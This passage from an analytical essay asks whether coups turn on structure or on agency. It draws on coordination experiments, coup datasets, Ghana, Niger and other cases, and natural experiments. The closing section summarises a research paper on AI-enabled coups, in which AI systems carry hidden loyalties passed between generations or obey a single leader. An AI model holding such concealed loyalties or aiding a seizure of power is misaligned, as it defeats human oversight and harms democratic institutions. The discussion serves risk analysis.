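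Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how large a committed minority has to be to change a group's established choice. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, pairs of members tried to give the same name to a picture, earning a little money if they agreed and losing some if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters brought in activists who always used a different one. The activists changed the group's choice when they made up about 25 per cent or more of its members, but not when they were fewer. In one case, adding a single activist was enough to change the result.

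The experiment by Centola and colleagues is good evidence that a small change in the size of a determined group can change the outcome, but it does not show that a quarter of an army or a country is enough to seize power. In their own model, the tipping point varies, for example with how many past rounds people remember. The participants also had no attachment to the old name, and nobody punished those who switched.

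### Turnout in Hong Kong and Germany

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) studied the question in a real protest, Hong Kong's annual democracy march on 1 July 2016. Before the march, they asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to attend and how many others they expected to go. The day before it, they told a random subset how many of the surveyed students planned to attend. Some learned that they had guessed too low, others too high.

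Hong Kong students who came to expect a larger turnout were less likely to march, and those who came to expect a smaller one were more likely to, the reverse of what Kuran assumed. A probable reason is that people who stayed at home would also share the benefits of democracy, so a student who expected a large crowd could leave the work to others. The march was also legal and fairly safe, so the protection of a large crowd mattered less than it would have in Leipzig in 1989.

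The finding does not hold for every movement. Hager and colleagues (2022) gave German activists higher or lower official estimates of the turnout at coming protests. Expecting a larger protest by their own side made supporters of a right-wing movement less willing to go, but made supporters of a left-wing one more willing. The researchers think social motives are stronger on the left. The study measured intentions, which are weaker evidence than attendance.

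The team that studied the 2016 Hong Kong march paid some students to attend the 2017 march. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn and colleagues report that these students were more likely to march again a year later, without payment, but only if enough of their friends had also received the offer. Expecting a large crowd of strangers may therefore discourage people from marching, while going with friends creates a lasting commitment. This fits Lenin's view of organisation better than the idea of a spontaneous cascade.

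### From students to soldiers

No experimenter can ask soldiers to risk execution, so applying these results to coups requires an argument about which features the two situations share. The Hong Kong result probably does not apply to an officer who has to choose a side. A student who stays at home still benefits if the movement wins, but an officer who stays loyal may lose his post or his life if the plotters win, so he has more reason to join them when he expects more of his colleagues to do so.

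The threshold rises if the officer can stay neutral. If neither side punishes neutral officers, neutrality is worth 0 whoever wins, and joining is the better choice only if the plotters' chance of success is above 80 per cent, instead of two thirds. Many officers would then wait, as most of the Petrograd garrison did in October 1917. This may suit plotters who only need officers not to intervene, but plotters who need active help have to make neutrality dangerous.

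Whether the danger of death keeps officers loyal depends on who faces it. If a failed rebel's payoff is −100 and a loyal officer's payoff on the losing side is only −1, joining is worthwhile only if the coup has at least a 98 per cent chance of success. If either side would kill its opponents after winning, the figure falls to about 50 per cent. The officer's politics and hopes of promotion then hardly matter, and he tries to pick the winner. Very high stakes can therefore make expectations about who will win more important than they are in a laboratory, although people who fear for their lives may calculate less calmly than participants playing for a few dollars.

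Soldiers also differ from students in having commanders. If his men still obey him, a colonel who changes sides may bring a thousand of them with him, most of whom have made no separate decision. In a disciplined army, the thresholds that matter therefore belong to a few dozen people who often know one another, and one well-placed plotter can change the outcome much more easily than in a crowd. Where discipline has collapsed, as in Petrograd, ordinary soldiers' thresholds matter too, and winning over a few colonels achieves much less.

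## Data and interviews on which coup attempts succeed

Officers who lived through real coups describe choosing sides much as the officer in the coordination game does. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He counts an attempt as successful if the plotters displace the government for at least a week and install a substantively different one (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). He also drew on hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority, a political science website for general readers.

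### Battles, elections and expectations

Singh tested his account against two others. One treats a coup as a battle, which the side with more troops or better tactics should win. Luttwak's handbook roughly assumes this. Singh replies that both sides hope to govern the country afterwards and so avoid heavy fighting. As Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or runs.

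Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they joined. They joined the side they expected to win, partly out of self-interest and partly because they did not want their men to die for a lost cause. This counts against the view that a coup is like an informal election among officers, in which the side that more of them favour should win.

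Singh concluded that plotters win by convincing other officers that victory is already settled, with nearly everyone on their side and only minor resistance, so they try to capture the main radio or television station early. Once on air, they should announce that they have won instead of explaining their grievances. Singh thinks Hugo Chávez's 1992 attempt in Venezuela failed, despite wide support, because its leaders sent a garbled message.

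Few scholars have asked so many coup participants why they acted as they did. But an officer looking back may say that he was protecting his men rather than admit that he backed a failed rebellion or deserted a president he had sworn to defend. Still, most coups kill few people, which supports the officers' account, since people fighting for their beliefs would probably fight harder.

### Ghana, 1967 to 1981

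In April 1967 a lieutenant, Samuel Arthur, drove to Accra with about 120 men, killed a leading general and took the radio station. Singh argues that Arthur came close to success because his broadcasts created a "fog of coup", in which senior officers could not tell how many units had joined him, so they held back. Middle-ranking officers loyal to the government then arrested the plotters. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz objects that the case is an odd example for Singh to choose, because loyalty mattered more than messaging. The objection is fair, though the broadcasts may still explain how such a small force got as far as it did.

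Two attempts in 1979 make a better comparison, because the same man led both within three weeks. On 15 May Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings and a few airmen tried to start a revolt in Accra, and the army soon arrested them. At his public trial, his complaints about corruption made him popular with ordinary soldiers. On 4 June soldiers freed him and took him to the radio station, and the government fell after a day of fighting.

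The economy and the state can hardly have changed in three weeks. But the trial had shown each discontented soldier that many others sympathised with Rawlings, which is the kind of change Singh's theory requires. It also won Rawlings new supporters, so the case fits the election account as well.

### The Soviet coup of August 1991

The men who deposed Gorbachev failed to hold power, although they included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and had tanks in Moscow. Their failure suggests that neither rank nor force decides coups. On the first evening, the acting president's hands shook during a televised press conference, and the state news programme showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, standing on a tank and calling for resistance.

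In Singh's account, Yeltsin's side then spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the Russian parliament at the last moment.

This is strong evidence against treating coups as battles, but weaker evidence against the election account, because Russians had elected Yeltsin only two months earlier and some soldiers did not want to fire on the crowd protecting him. The false reports may have worked because they were plausible.

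### Germany, Japan and Turkey

Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so his conclusions may be partly specific to that country. Anderson adds that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from countries such as Chile, where the 1973 coup broke a long tradition of legal government. Officers who have seen several coups know how they usually go, so they may find it easier to back whichever side they expect to win.

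Orbach tests the theory on two earlier coups. On 20 July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, and some wavering officers believed it at first. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and after the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive, even some earlier supporters deserted. Both sides had assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived.

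In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt in Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and it collapsed within days.

Orbach concludes that ideology matters more than Singh allows. This is easier to reconcile with Singh's view than it seems, because even an officer who hated Hitler had to consider what other soldiers believed. A widely shared ideology can therefore decide a coup's outcome by changing what officers expect one another to do. But ideology changes slowly and plotters cannot alter it with a broadcast, so these cases give structure a larger role than Singh does.

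In July 2016 rebel soldiers in Turkey seized the state broadcaster and announced that they were in control, as Singh would have advised. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to capture, appeared on a rival channel via a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The case is fairly consistent with the idea that expectations decide coups, but it undermines the advice to seize one station, because officers and civilians now have many other sources of news. It also counts against Singh's view that street protests hardly affect the result.

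### Rank and political position

Singh divided coup leaders into three levels: generals at the top, majors to colonels in the middle, and captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers at the bottom. He found that the higher the leader's rank, the more likely the coup was to succeed. In his view, senior officers can use their connections and authority to make a coup look settled. But generals usually also command more troops, and other officers may think generals have a better right to rule, so the link between rank and success is compatible with all three accounts of how coups work.

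*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) classifies coup leaders by their position in politics. Elite officers are military men who already share in government, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a junta. All other coup leaders count as combat officers. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he overthrew Egypt's king in 1952 and when he removed General Naguib in 1954. The 1952 coup counts as a combat officers' coup, although it included a general, and the 1954 coup counts as an elite officers' coup because Nasser by then belonged to the junta.

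In 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, elite officers succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time (about 146 of 191 attempts) and combat officers only 29 per cent (about 83 of 286). The gap is too large to be due to chance.

An officer's position also affects who rules after a coup. In dictatorships, coups by combat officers roughly doubled the chance of a change to democracy within about two years, whereas coups by elite officers had no clear effect. Both kinds of coup made it much more likely that one dictatorship would replace another.

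The Colpus dataset classifies coups by type and records how violent they were. John Chin, who leads the research team, reports in allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* (2025) that 299 of 601 attempts since 1946 succeeded. When nobody threatens force, usually because the security forces stay united under their commanders, 85 per cent succeed. Fewer than 40 per cent succeed when the fighting kills more than a thousand people. Plotters who already have the army with them do not need to fight, so the lack of violence is often a result of their strength rather than the reason they succeed.

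For a captain who plans to stage a coup next week, rank is a structural condition, because he cannot become a general in time. Over several years, rank partly reflects choices, because rulers promote people they trust and ambitious officers seek posts close to power. How an officer uses his rank is always a form of agency. Some 45 coups by elite officers failed and 83 by combat officers succeeded, so rank does not fully determine the outcome. Skill may also matter, as may luck, foreign help and the mood of the army.

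### The selection effect

Plotters try to act when they expect to win, which distorts any comparison of successful and failed coups. Suppose there are 100 groups of plotters in weak states and 100 in strong states. Each group knows whether its chance of success is 60 per cent or 10 per cent, and acts only if it is 60 per cent.

| | Weak states | Strong states |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a 60 per cent chance | 60 | 10 |
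| Groups with a 10 per cent chance | 40 | 90 |
| Attempts | 60 | 10 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Share that would succeed if every group acted | 40 per cent | 15 per cent |

In this example, the weak states would have about 36 successful coups and the strong states six, even though attempts succeed at the same rate in both. The difference arises because conditions in the strong states stop people from trying, so data on launched coups understate the importance of those conditions.

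Governments also stop some plots early enough that the data omit them. Mali's rulers arrested two generals and more than fifty soldiers over an alleged coup attempt in August 2025, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). If senior officers' failures are more often early arrests, their 76 per cent success rate overstates their luck or skill.

Real plotters select less carefully than those in the example. If they all waited for better than even odds and judged those odds correctly, clearly more than half of coups would succeed, but only about half do. Combat officers launched 286 attempts, most of which failed. Some must have overestimated their chances, while others may have acted because they expected arrest or death at the front anyway. Senior officers probably hear more about the army's mood and have comfortable careers to lose, so they can wait for a better chance. Part of the gap in success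 rates between the two groups may therefore come from when they choose to act.

### Two-stage models and rival armed forces

Two-stage models try to correct for selection by studying attempts and outcomes together:

an attempt occurs if a + b × conditions + u > 0

it succeeds if c + d × conditions + v > 0

The terms u and v stand for everything the dataset leaves out, such as a secret promise from the commander of the palace guard. When somebody attempts a coup in a country that looks safe, u is probably high, and the same hidden advantage is likely to raise v. The model estimates how closely u and v are related and uses that estimate to adjust the results for success.

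The adjustment works best if some factor affects whether people attempt a coup but has no direct effect on whether the attempt succeeds, and such factors are hard to find. If both equations contain the same factors, the adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how u and v vary, which nobody can check directly.

Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, applied a model of this kind to 151 countries from the early 1960s to 2008, with nearly the same factors in both equations. He distinguished measures that make soldiers less willing to rebel from measures that make them less able to. Higher military spending per soldier went with fewer attempts. The yearly chance of an attempt fell from 3.3 per cent at the 20th percentile of spending to 1.9 per cent at the 80th. Attempts were also less likely to succeed where spending was higher, perhaps because contented soldiers resist a coup.

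Rival armed forces, such as presidential guards and militarised police, had no clear effect on how often coups were attempted but seemed to make attempts less likely to succeed. As a measure combining the number and size of these forces rose over the same range, the estimated chance of success fell from 69 to 36 per cent. With a simple count of forces able to fight on the ground, it fell from 77 to 22 per cent. These drops are large, but the estimates come from only 83 and 141 observations and are significant at the 10 per cent level rather than the usual 5 per cent.

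Powell's article of the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000 and concludes that both kinds of coup-proofing deter coup activity. The result on attempts may therefore depend on the years and measures used. His example of Zaire also points towards deterrence. Mobutu Sese Seko had built one of the world's most divided security systems by 1980, and Powell notes that the "coups" later attributed to Mobutu's opponents were plots that nobody carried out.

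The political scientist Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), agrees that rival forces make coups more likely to fail and finds little sign that they discourage attempts. She also finds that creating a new rival force can provoke an attempt, because regular officers resent losing money and status to it. This helps explain a puzzle in Powell's results. A presidential guard is visible, so it should discourage plotters who choose their moment carefully. But a new guard might frighten some officers and anger others, leaving the number of attempts much the same.

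A rival force limits what plotters can do, but a ruler chose to build it. Its effect on whether coups succeed is therefore also evidence that deliberate action by the government matters.

### Four attempts in 2025 and 2026

The table sets out the factors that Singh, Powell and De Bruin would look for in two recent African coups that succeeded and two attempts that failed.

| | Madagascar, October 2025 | Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Benin, December 2025 | Niger, August 2026 |
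|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | A colonel commanding the CAPSAT unit | Generals | A lieutenant colonel | Young front-line soldiers, many from special forces |
| Broadcasting | The colonel announced the takeover on national radio | The president announced his own removal, and officers confirmed it on state television | Plotters briefly held the state broadcaster | Attackers failed to take state television |
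| Forces that fought for the ruler | None for long | None for long | Loyal army units | The presidential guard |
| Foreign troops or aircraft for the ruler | None | None | Nigerian | Russian and Algerian |
| Result | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |

Rank does not neatly separate the successful coups from the failed ones, since a colonel succeeded in Madagascar and a lieutenant colonel failed in Benin. Colonel Randrianirina is also hard to classify. He held no government post, so Albrecht and colleagues would probably call him a combat officer, but Chin counts the coup as involving senior officers and government insiders. Chin also lists the mass protests, the low level of violence and earlier successful coups among the factors that favoured the coup.

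CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so other soldiers had already seen it support the winning side. On 12 October 2025 its officers declared that all orders to the armed forces would now come from their headquarters. They had not yet taken over the state, but they presented the outcome to every other unit as settled, much as Singh recommends.

In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced the coup himself. Such an announcement could be among the most effective ways to convince officers that resistance is pointless. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reports that it also led the opposition to suspect he had staged the coup to escape an election defeat. Embaló denies this. The High Military Command, the junta that replaced him, said it had acted to prevent civil war, according to The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Still Has No Election Date* (2026).

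If he did stage it, the event was closer to a failed self-coup and is weak evidence of how generals defeat a president. In autumn 2026, after he announced plans to return and stand for election, the junta removed his allies from the army and government. This makes it less likely that he was still in control, though the generals could have turned on a former partner. Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 the junta postponed the elections for two more years, to November 2028.

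In Benin, as in Turkey, officers who could see that the government was still resisting had good reason to doubt the plotters' broadcast.

The soldiers in Niger came closer to winning than their rank would suggest. Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026) reports that they seized Base 101, an airbase in Niamey that houses military aircraft and drones. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guards who fought them there, and were also trying to win over soldiers stationed outside the city.

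But the mutineers in Niamey had no general to vouch for them, and the guard drove them back from the palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television went off the air for just over an hour, but *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (Benin Web TV, 2026) says the mutineers never captured it. Soldiers elsewhere therefore had little reason to think the mutiny would succeed.

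The mutineers held the airbase for hours until Russia's Africa Corps, with an estimated 200 to 300 men in the country, attacked them on the ground and from the air. Algeria also sent four fighter jets at Niger's request, according to *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026). Afterwards state television showed dozens of captured soldiers live, which made it clear to the army that the mutineers had lost.

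Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautions that the public evidence does not yet establish an organised plan to take power. If the soldiers mainly wanted better support at the front, they may never have prepared the steps Singh thinks a coup needs.

Both rulers who survived had foreign help, and the two who fell had none. However, foreign allies can only rescue a government that has not already collapsed. The governments in Benin and Niger asked for help while their own troops were still fighting, but Rajoelina had lost his army before he left the country. Foreign help may have decided the outcome in Niger, where the mutineers outnumbered the loyal troops, but it could do so only because the guard had kept the palace.

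General Abdourahamane Tchiani, Niger's ruler, has favoured that guard since he took power, giving it the best equipment and the safest postings while regular units fight the jihadists. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou writes in The Conversation Africa that such unequal treatment leads to revolt. In 2025, soldiers at a remote garrison in Termit mutinied over shortages, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Tchiani's coup-proofing helped defeat the attempt of August 2026, though it may also have been one of the causes.

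Tchiani replaced the army's chief of staff on 11 September. He had commanded the presidential guard for twelve years before he used it to overthrow President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023, which shows another limit of relying on a guard.

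## Natural experiments on hardship, leaders and outside sponsors

Choices like those of Tchiani and the mutineers shape almost everything in the record of coups, so causes are hard to separate from effects. In a natural experiment, chance changes one cause while the others stay much the same. For example, a drought ruins the harvest in one place and spares another, or an assassin's bullet misses by a few inches. Neither accident depends on the strength of the state or the skill of the plotters, so a later difference in politics is probably due to the harvest or the bullet.

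Natural experiments are the closest thing to a fair test between explanations based on structural conditions and those based on organised agency, but they do not test every point of disagreement. For example, it is hard to think of a chance event that would make one group of plotters better organised than another without changing anything else.

### Weather and coup attempts

A recession may provoke a coup, but fear of a coup can also drive away investors and cause a recession. Rain helps to separate the two, because coups do not affect it. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall in this way to study civil conflict in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. They found that a five-point fall in growth made conflict half as likely again the following year. The method, which economists call instrumental variables, compares two effects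 of the same rain:

effect of income on politics = effect of rain on politics ÷ effect of rain on income

Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, applied the method to coup attempts, using both rainfall and temperature. In a summary of the research, Kim (2014) reported that a fall in growth of 6 to 8 percentage points raised the chance of an attempt by about 9 to 11 points, enough to more than triple the average yearly risk of about 4 per cent. In ordinary regressions, which compare growth and coups directly, the same fall raised the chance by only 0.08 to 0.6 points.

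Part of this gap may come from errors in the growth data. Kim used four sets of figures for economic growth, and the correlations between them ranged from only 0.49 to 0.78. Random errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is, and using weather to estimate the effect of growth reduces this problem.

Kim also distinguishes temporary losses of income from lasting ones. A bad harvest may weaken a government for a year, but a lasting loss also reduces what plotters would gain by seizing power. Consistent with this, he found that income changes caused by oil prices, which tend to last, had little effect on coups. However, oil exporters differ in many ways from countries that depend on rain, so the type of shock may not explain the difference in results.

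The main doubt about Kim's method is its assumption that weather affects coups only through income. Gerling (2016), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, used rainfall in 39 sub-Saharan countries to isolate the effect of urban protests on coup attempts. If rain keeps protesters at home whatever their income, Kim's estimate of the effect of income includes some of the effect of protest. Gerling's estimate of the effect of protest would likewise include some of the effect of income if poor harvests make officers restless even without protests. Kim did find that growth affects coups partly through protests, which may explain some of the overlap.

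The size of income's effect depends on this assumption, but the link between weather and coup attempts does not. Kim's result is good evidence that unplanned events influence whether people attempt a coup, and weaker evidence that the effect is as large as 9 to 11 points. Because a bad harvest is a short-term trigger, the result does not show that long-standing poverty causes coups.

### Rain and openings for democracy

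Madagascar held free elections after a severe drought in 1990. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, looked for the same pattern across sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. In countries without democracy, 10 per cent less rain reduced income by about 0.95 per cent and raised the chance of a transition to democracy about a year later by 1.25 percentage points. That is about 1.3 points for each 1 per cent of lost income, a large effect given that the average chance of a transition was 3.6 per cent a year.

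Brückner and Ciccone explain the result with a theory by economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this theory, people lose less by protesting when they can earn less from working. They also know that this opportunity will pass, so they reject promises that the ruler could break once the economy recovers. The ruler may then concede democracy to avoid the losses that repression would bring. Hardship therefore creates an opportunity, but citizens have to use it and the ruler has to decide how to respond.

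Brückner and Ciccone found no measurable effect of rainfall on coups against democracies. But they had only 255 country-years for this test, and the margin of error for the effect of a 10 per cent fall in rain was more than two percentage points either way. The test could easily have missed an effect on coups as large as the effect on transitions. It also left out coups against dictators, which Kim's data include.

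Rain may affect democracy in ways other than through income. Brückner and Ciccone point out that floods can block roads and make protests harder to organise, while drought sends young men from the countryside to the cities, where organising is easier. To check, they looked at countries with small farming sectors and found that rain had no clear effect on either income or democracy. This suggests that income matters, though the estimates for those countries are imprecise.

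Rainfall data create further problems. Schultz and Mankin (2018) warn that politics can affect the quality of weather measurements. Brückner and Ciccone report that the average number of working rain gauges per country fell from 40 in the 1960s to 8 after 2000, so they relied on estimates that combine gauge and satellite data. With gauge data alone, they found no significant effect of rainfall on income for the period they studied.

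The results also depend on how scholars define a dry year. Brückner and Ciccone compare rainfall with its usual level, because people's incentive to protest depends on whether times are worse now than they expect them to be later. If they instead compare each year with the one before, the link with democracy may hold, disappear or reverse, depending on the measure of democracy.

Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found that the link between rainfall and growth weakened after 2000, which makes rainfall-based methods less useful for studying the African coups of the 2020s. Buhaug (2015) examined half a century of data from sub-Saharan Africa and confirmed that more rain generally increases harvests, but did not find the expected link between harvests and political violence. Coups and democratic transitions may not follow the same pattern as political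 violence in general, but his result is a reason not to assume that hardship usually leads to revolt.

### Drought in France and Mexico

In 1788 heat and drought ruined much of the French harvest, and the following July peasants attacked their landlords' castles. Waldinger (2023), in *Let them eat cake*, compared weather records with the locations of 299 of these revolts in 3,666 cantons, or small districts. About 8 per cent of cantons had a revolt. Among cantons with little rain, the hotter ones were 4.7 percentage points more likely to revolt than the cooler ones, an increase of more than half. Differences in rainfall among the hotter cantons had no significant effect, so the result mainly reflects heat. The effect was larger for the earlier revolts, from which unrest spread to other areas.

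Waldinger also studied lists of grievances that communities drew up in the spring of 1789, before the revolts. In the 608 cantons whose lists survive in her collection, people in hotter areas asked for more political changes, such as a free press and elected town officials. The same difference in heat added about 0.4 demands to an average of 1.28, although the statistical evidence is weaker. This suggests that a bad harvest could change what people wanted from politics within a year, which bears on the question about ideas that Sewell and Skocpol left open.

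The weather figures for 1788 come partly from tree rings and other indirect records, and they cover squares about 50 kilometres wide, so neighbouring cantons often have the same figures. The most affected areas also had lower literacy and fewer people per square mile, and Waldinger can adjust only for the differences she measured. Heat raised the risk of revolt but does little to predict which cantons revolted, since all the factors in her main model together explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in where revolts occurred.

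Every French canton belonged to the same bankrupt kingdom, so evidence from France alone cannot show whether the drought would have been as dangerous under a solvent king. Garfias and Sellars (2018) compared the effects of drought under a stronger and a weaker state in Mexico, which Spain ruled until 1821. Drought made small peasant revolts more likely but did not lead to large-scale insurgency until Napoleon's invasion of Spain in 1808 weakened the Crown. After that, the effect of drought on rebellion was about ten times as large.

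This is some of the best evidence for Skocpol's view that discontent becomes revolutionary mainly when the state is weak, and it also fits Belkin and Schofer's account of triggers. However, the invasion affected all of Mexico at once, so other changes in the same years may have contributed. The insurgency also became a long war of independence rather than a sudden seizure of power.

### Secret American decisions to back coups

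A foreign government's promise of support can change a coup's prospects within a day. A few people deliberately choose whether to make that promise, but for the officers planning the coup it is a condition largely outside their control. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) uses the share prices of multinational companies that stood to gain if a coup succeeded to estimate the importance of such decisions.

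They looked for coups that the United States had secretly authorised against governments that had nationalised a company's property. Naked Capitalism's *How Much Are the NSA and CIA Front Running Markets* (2013) quotes the selection rules from a 2008 draft, which also required a timeline of events from the CIA or one based on its documents. Ordinary investors could not know when officials had made a secret decision, so other news about the company should have coincided with it only by accident. Dube and colleagues then measured the abnormal return, the part of a share's rise or fall that normal market movements do not explain:

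abnormal return = actual return − return expected without the event

Dube and colleagues estimate that the shares of a fully nationalised company rose abnormally by 9 per cent in the four days after an authorisation and by more than 13 per cent over sixteen days. The authorisations explained more of the total rise than the coups did, presumably because prices had already risen by the time the coups began. People with access to the secret, or people they had told, were probably buying shares.

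If traders think a successful coup has become more likely, the company's share price should rise by roughly the increase in that chance multiplied by the percentage the shares would gain from a successful coup. If that gain were 50 per cent, a 9 per cent rise would imply that traders thought American support had raised the chance of success by 18 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, since most traders did not know about the decision and may have kept the price down.

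These prices record what people expected at the time, so hindsight cannot distort them as it can memoirs. But the traders may have misjudged how much American support would help, or expected the United States to recover the company's property in some other way. The sample includes only a handful of operations, and officials had presumably chosen targets they considered vulnerable.

The headline figure is less typical than it sounds, because most of the companies had been only partly nationalised. In a 2009 draft, Dube and colleagues reported that these companies had an average abnormal return of only 1.5 per cent over four days.

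The American operations against Cuba, including the widely publicised and poorly executed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, had no effect on share prices. Dube and colleagues take this as a sign that prices responded to believable secret information. It also suggests that traders did not treat American support as a guarantee of success.

### Assassinations that succeeded and failed

Nobody can repeat October 1917 without Lenin, but assassination attempts come close to removing a leader at random. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had kept him from flying and he had to catch a train. Idi Amin survived an attack in 1976 when a grenade bounced off his chest.

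Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. They searched newspapers for attacks between 1875 and 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. For the main comparison they used only the 251 cases in which the attacker actually used the weapon. Before the attack, countries where the leader died resembled those where the leader survived on seven of eight characteristics, including democracy, war and the leader's time in office. Only population size clearly differed, and one difference in eight could easily be due to chance.

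A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow the country's rules, and the effects seem to have lasted at least ten years. The death of a democratic leader made no comparable difference. A new prime minister inherits the same courts, parliament and elections, whereas an autocrat's death can remove the person on whom the system depends.

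The comparison alone cannot show whether a leader's death made democracy more likely or survival led to a crackdown. A less reliable comparison with years in which nobody attacked the leader suggests that most of the difference came from the deaths, and that failed attempts slightly reduced the chance of democracy. Since about three-quarters of attempts fail, the average attempt has little effect.

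Jones and Olken studied rulers who already controlled a state and could change its institutions, and they left out assassinations by people trying to seize power for themselves. Their result therefore doesn't directly show whether a skilful leader makes a coup more likely to succeed. But if individual autocrats matter this much, it matters who ends up in power, even when a weak state would probably have fallen to somebody else.

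### Exiled revolutionaries in American towns

*Leadership in Social Movements* (Dippel and Heblich, 2021) examines whether leaders can mobilise followers by studying the Forty-Eighters, leaders of the failed German revolution of 1848–49. German governments expelled hundreds of them, and many settled in the United States and campaigned against slavery. During the Civil War, enlistment in the Union Army was two-thirds higher in towns where they had settled. The exiles worked mainly through local newspapers and social clubs, and also went on speaking tours, according to the American Economic Association.

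In a 2018 version of the paper, Dippel and Heblich also reported fewer desertions from companies in which Forty-Eighters served. This finding is especially relevant to the dispute because Lenin and Selznick both thought that organisation mattered most when members were under pressure. The Forty-Eighters' towns were also more likely to later form a branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

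The element of chance in the study is that events in Germany brought these leaders to America. But the exiles could choose where to live, and they may have preferred towns that already opposed slavery. Leaders and followers often resemble each other, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Economists call this the reflection problem. UCLA Anderson Review noted that Dippel and Heblich, while working on a 2017 draft, were still investigating whether the exiles had influenced anyone besides German Americans. If the exiles had not, the result would mainly describe leadership within a close community.

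The Forty-Eighters changed how many people took part in a country that had elections, a working government and, in most of the North, a free press, so leaders can matter outside dictatorships. Jones and Olken measured a different outcome, changes in the political system itself. Perhaps leaders can persuade people in many kinds of country but can change institutions mainly where those institutions depend on one person.

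Enlistment is still only indirect evidence about seizures of power. A Union volunteer risked his life, but he was joining a lawful government's army and did not face execution as a traitor if his neighbours stayed at home. The Forty-Eighters had tried to lead a revolution against German governments without such support, and were defeated in 1849. Twelve years later, many of them succeeded as recruiters in America, where the government wanted the soldiers they could bring.

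## The argument that AI would free plotters from needing followers

The Forty-Eighters mattered in the Civil War because other people followed them. Seizures of power have also needed followers. Several failed partly because too few people would cooperate, including the Moscow coup of 1991 and Kapp's putsch in Berlin.

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove plotters' need for followers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers have some power because they can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that if machines could do these people's work, one person or a small group could rely on advanced AI systems to seize power, even in an established democracy where soldiers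 are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

The history of coups mostly supports this premise, but plotters need active help from some people and inaction from nearly everyone else. In Petrograd in October 1917, the Bolsheviks needed most of the garrison only to stay out of the way. AI could replace the helpers, but that alone would not stop everyone else from resisting.

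### Three routes to power

Forethought assumed AI far beyond that of April 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and would control robots that could fully replace soldiers. It noted that experts disagreed about when this would happen, but many thought it plausible within five or ten years. It also estimated that by 2030 AI companies could have enough computing power to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. This estimate of computing capacity does not show that anyone will know how to build the system.

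The simplest route is for a leader to replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief. If a war seemed close, the army might deploy the robots before anyone had settled what they should do when an order was illegal. The result would probably be a self-coup. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that he expected such a coup to involve little violence. He expected the president to ignore the courts and the legislature more and more openly, and to use the robots to send protesters home.

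An AI system might also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for somebody else. Forethought thinks a senior executive of a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this. If AI did most of the company's research, few people would be able to notice, and each generation of systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the next, eventually including systems the army bought. Forethought accepted that doing this to a prominent AI system undetected would have been very difficult in 2025.

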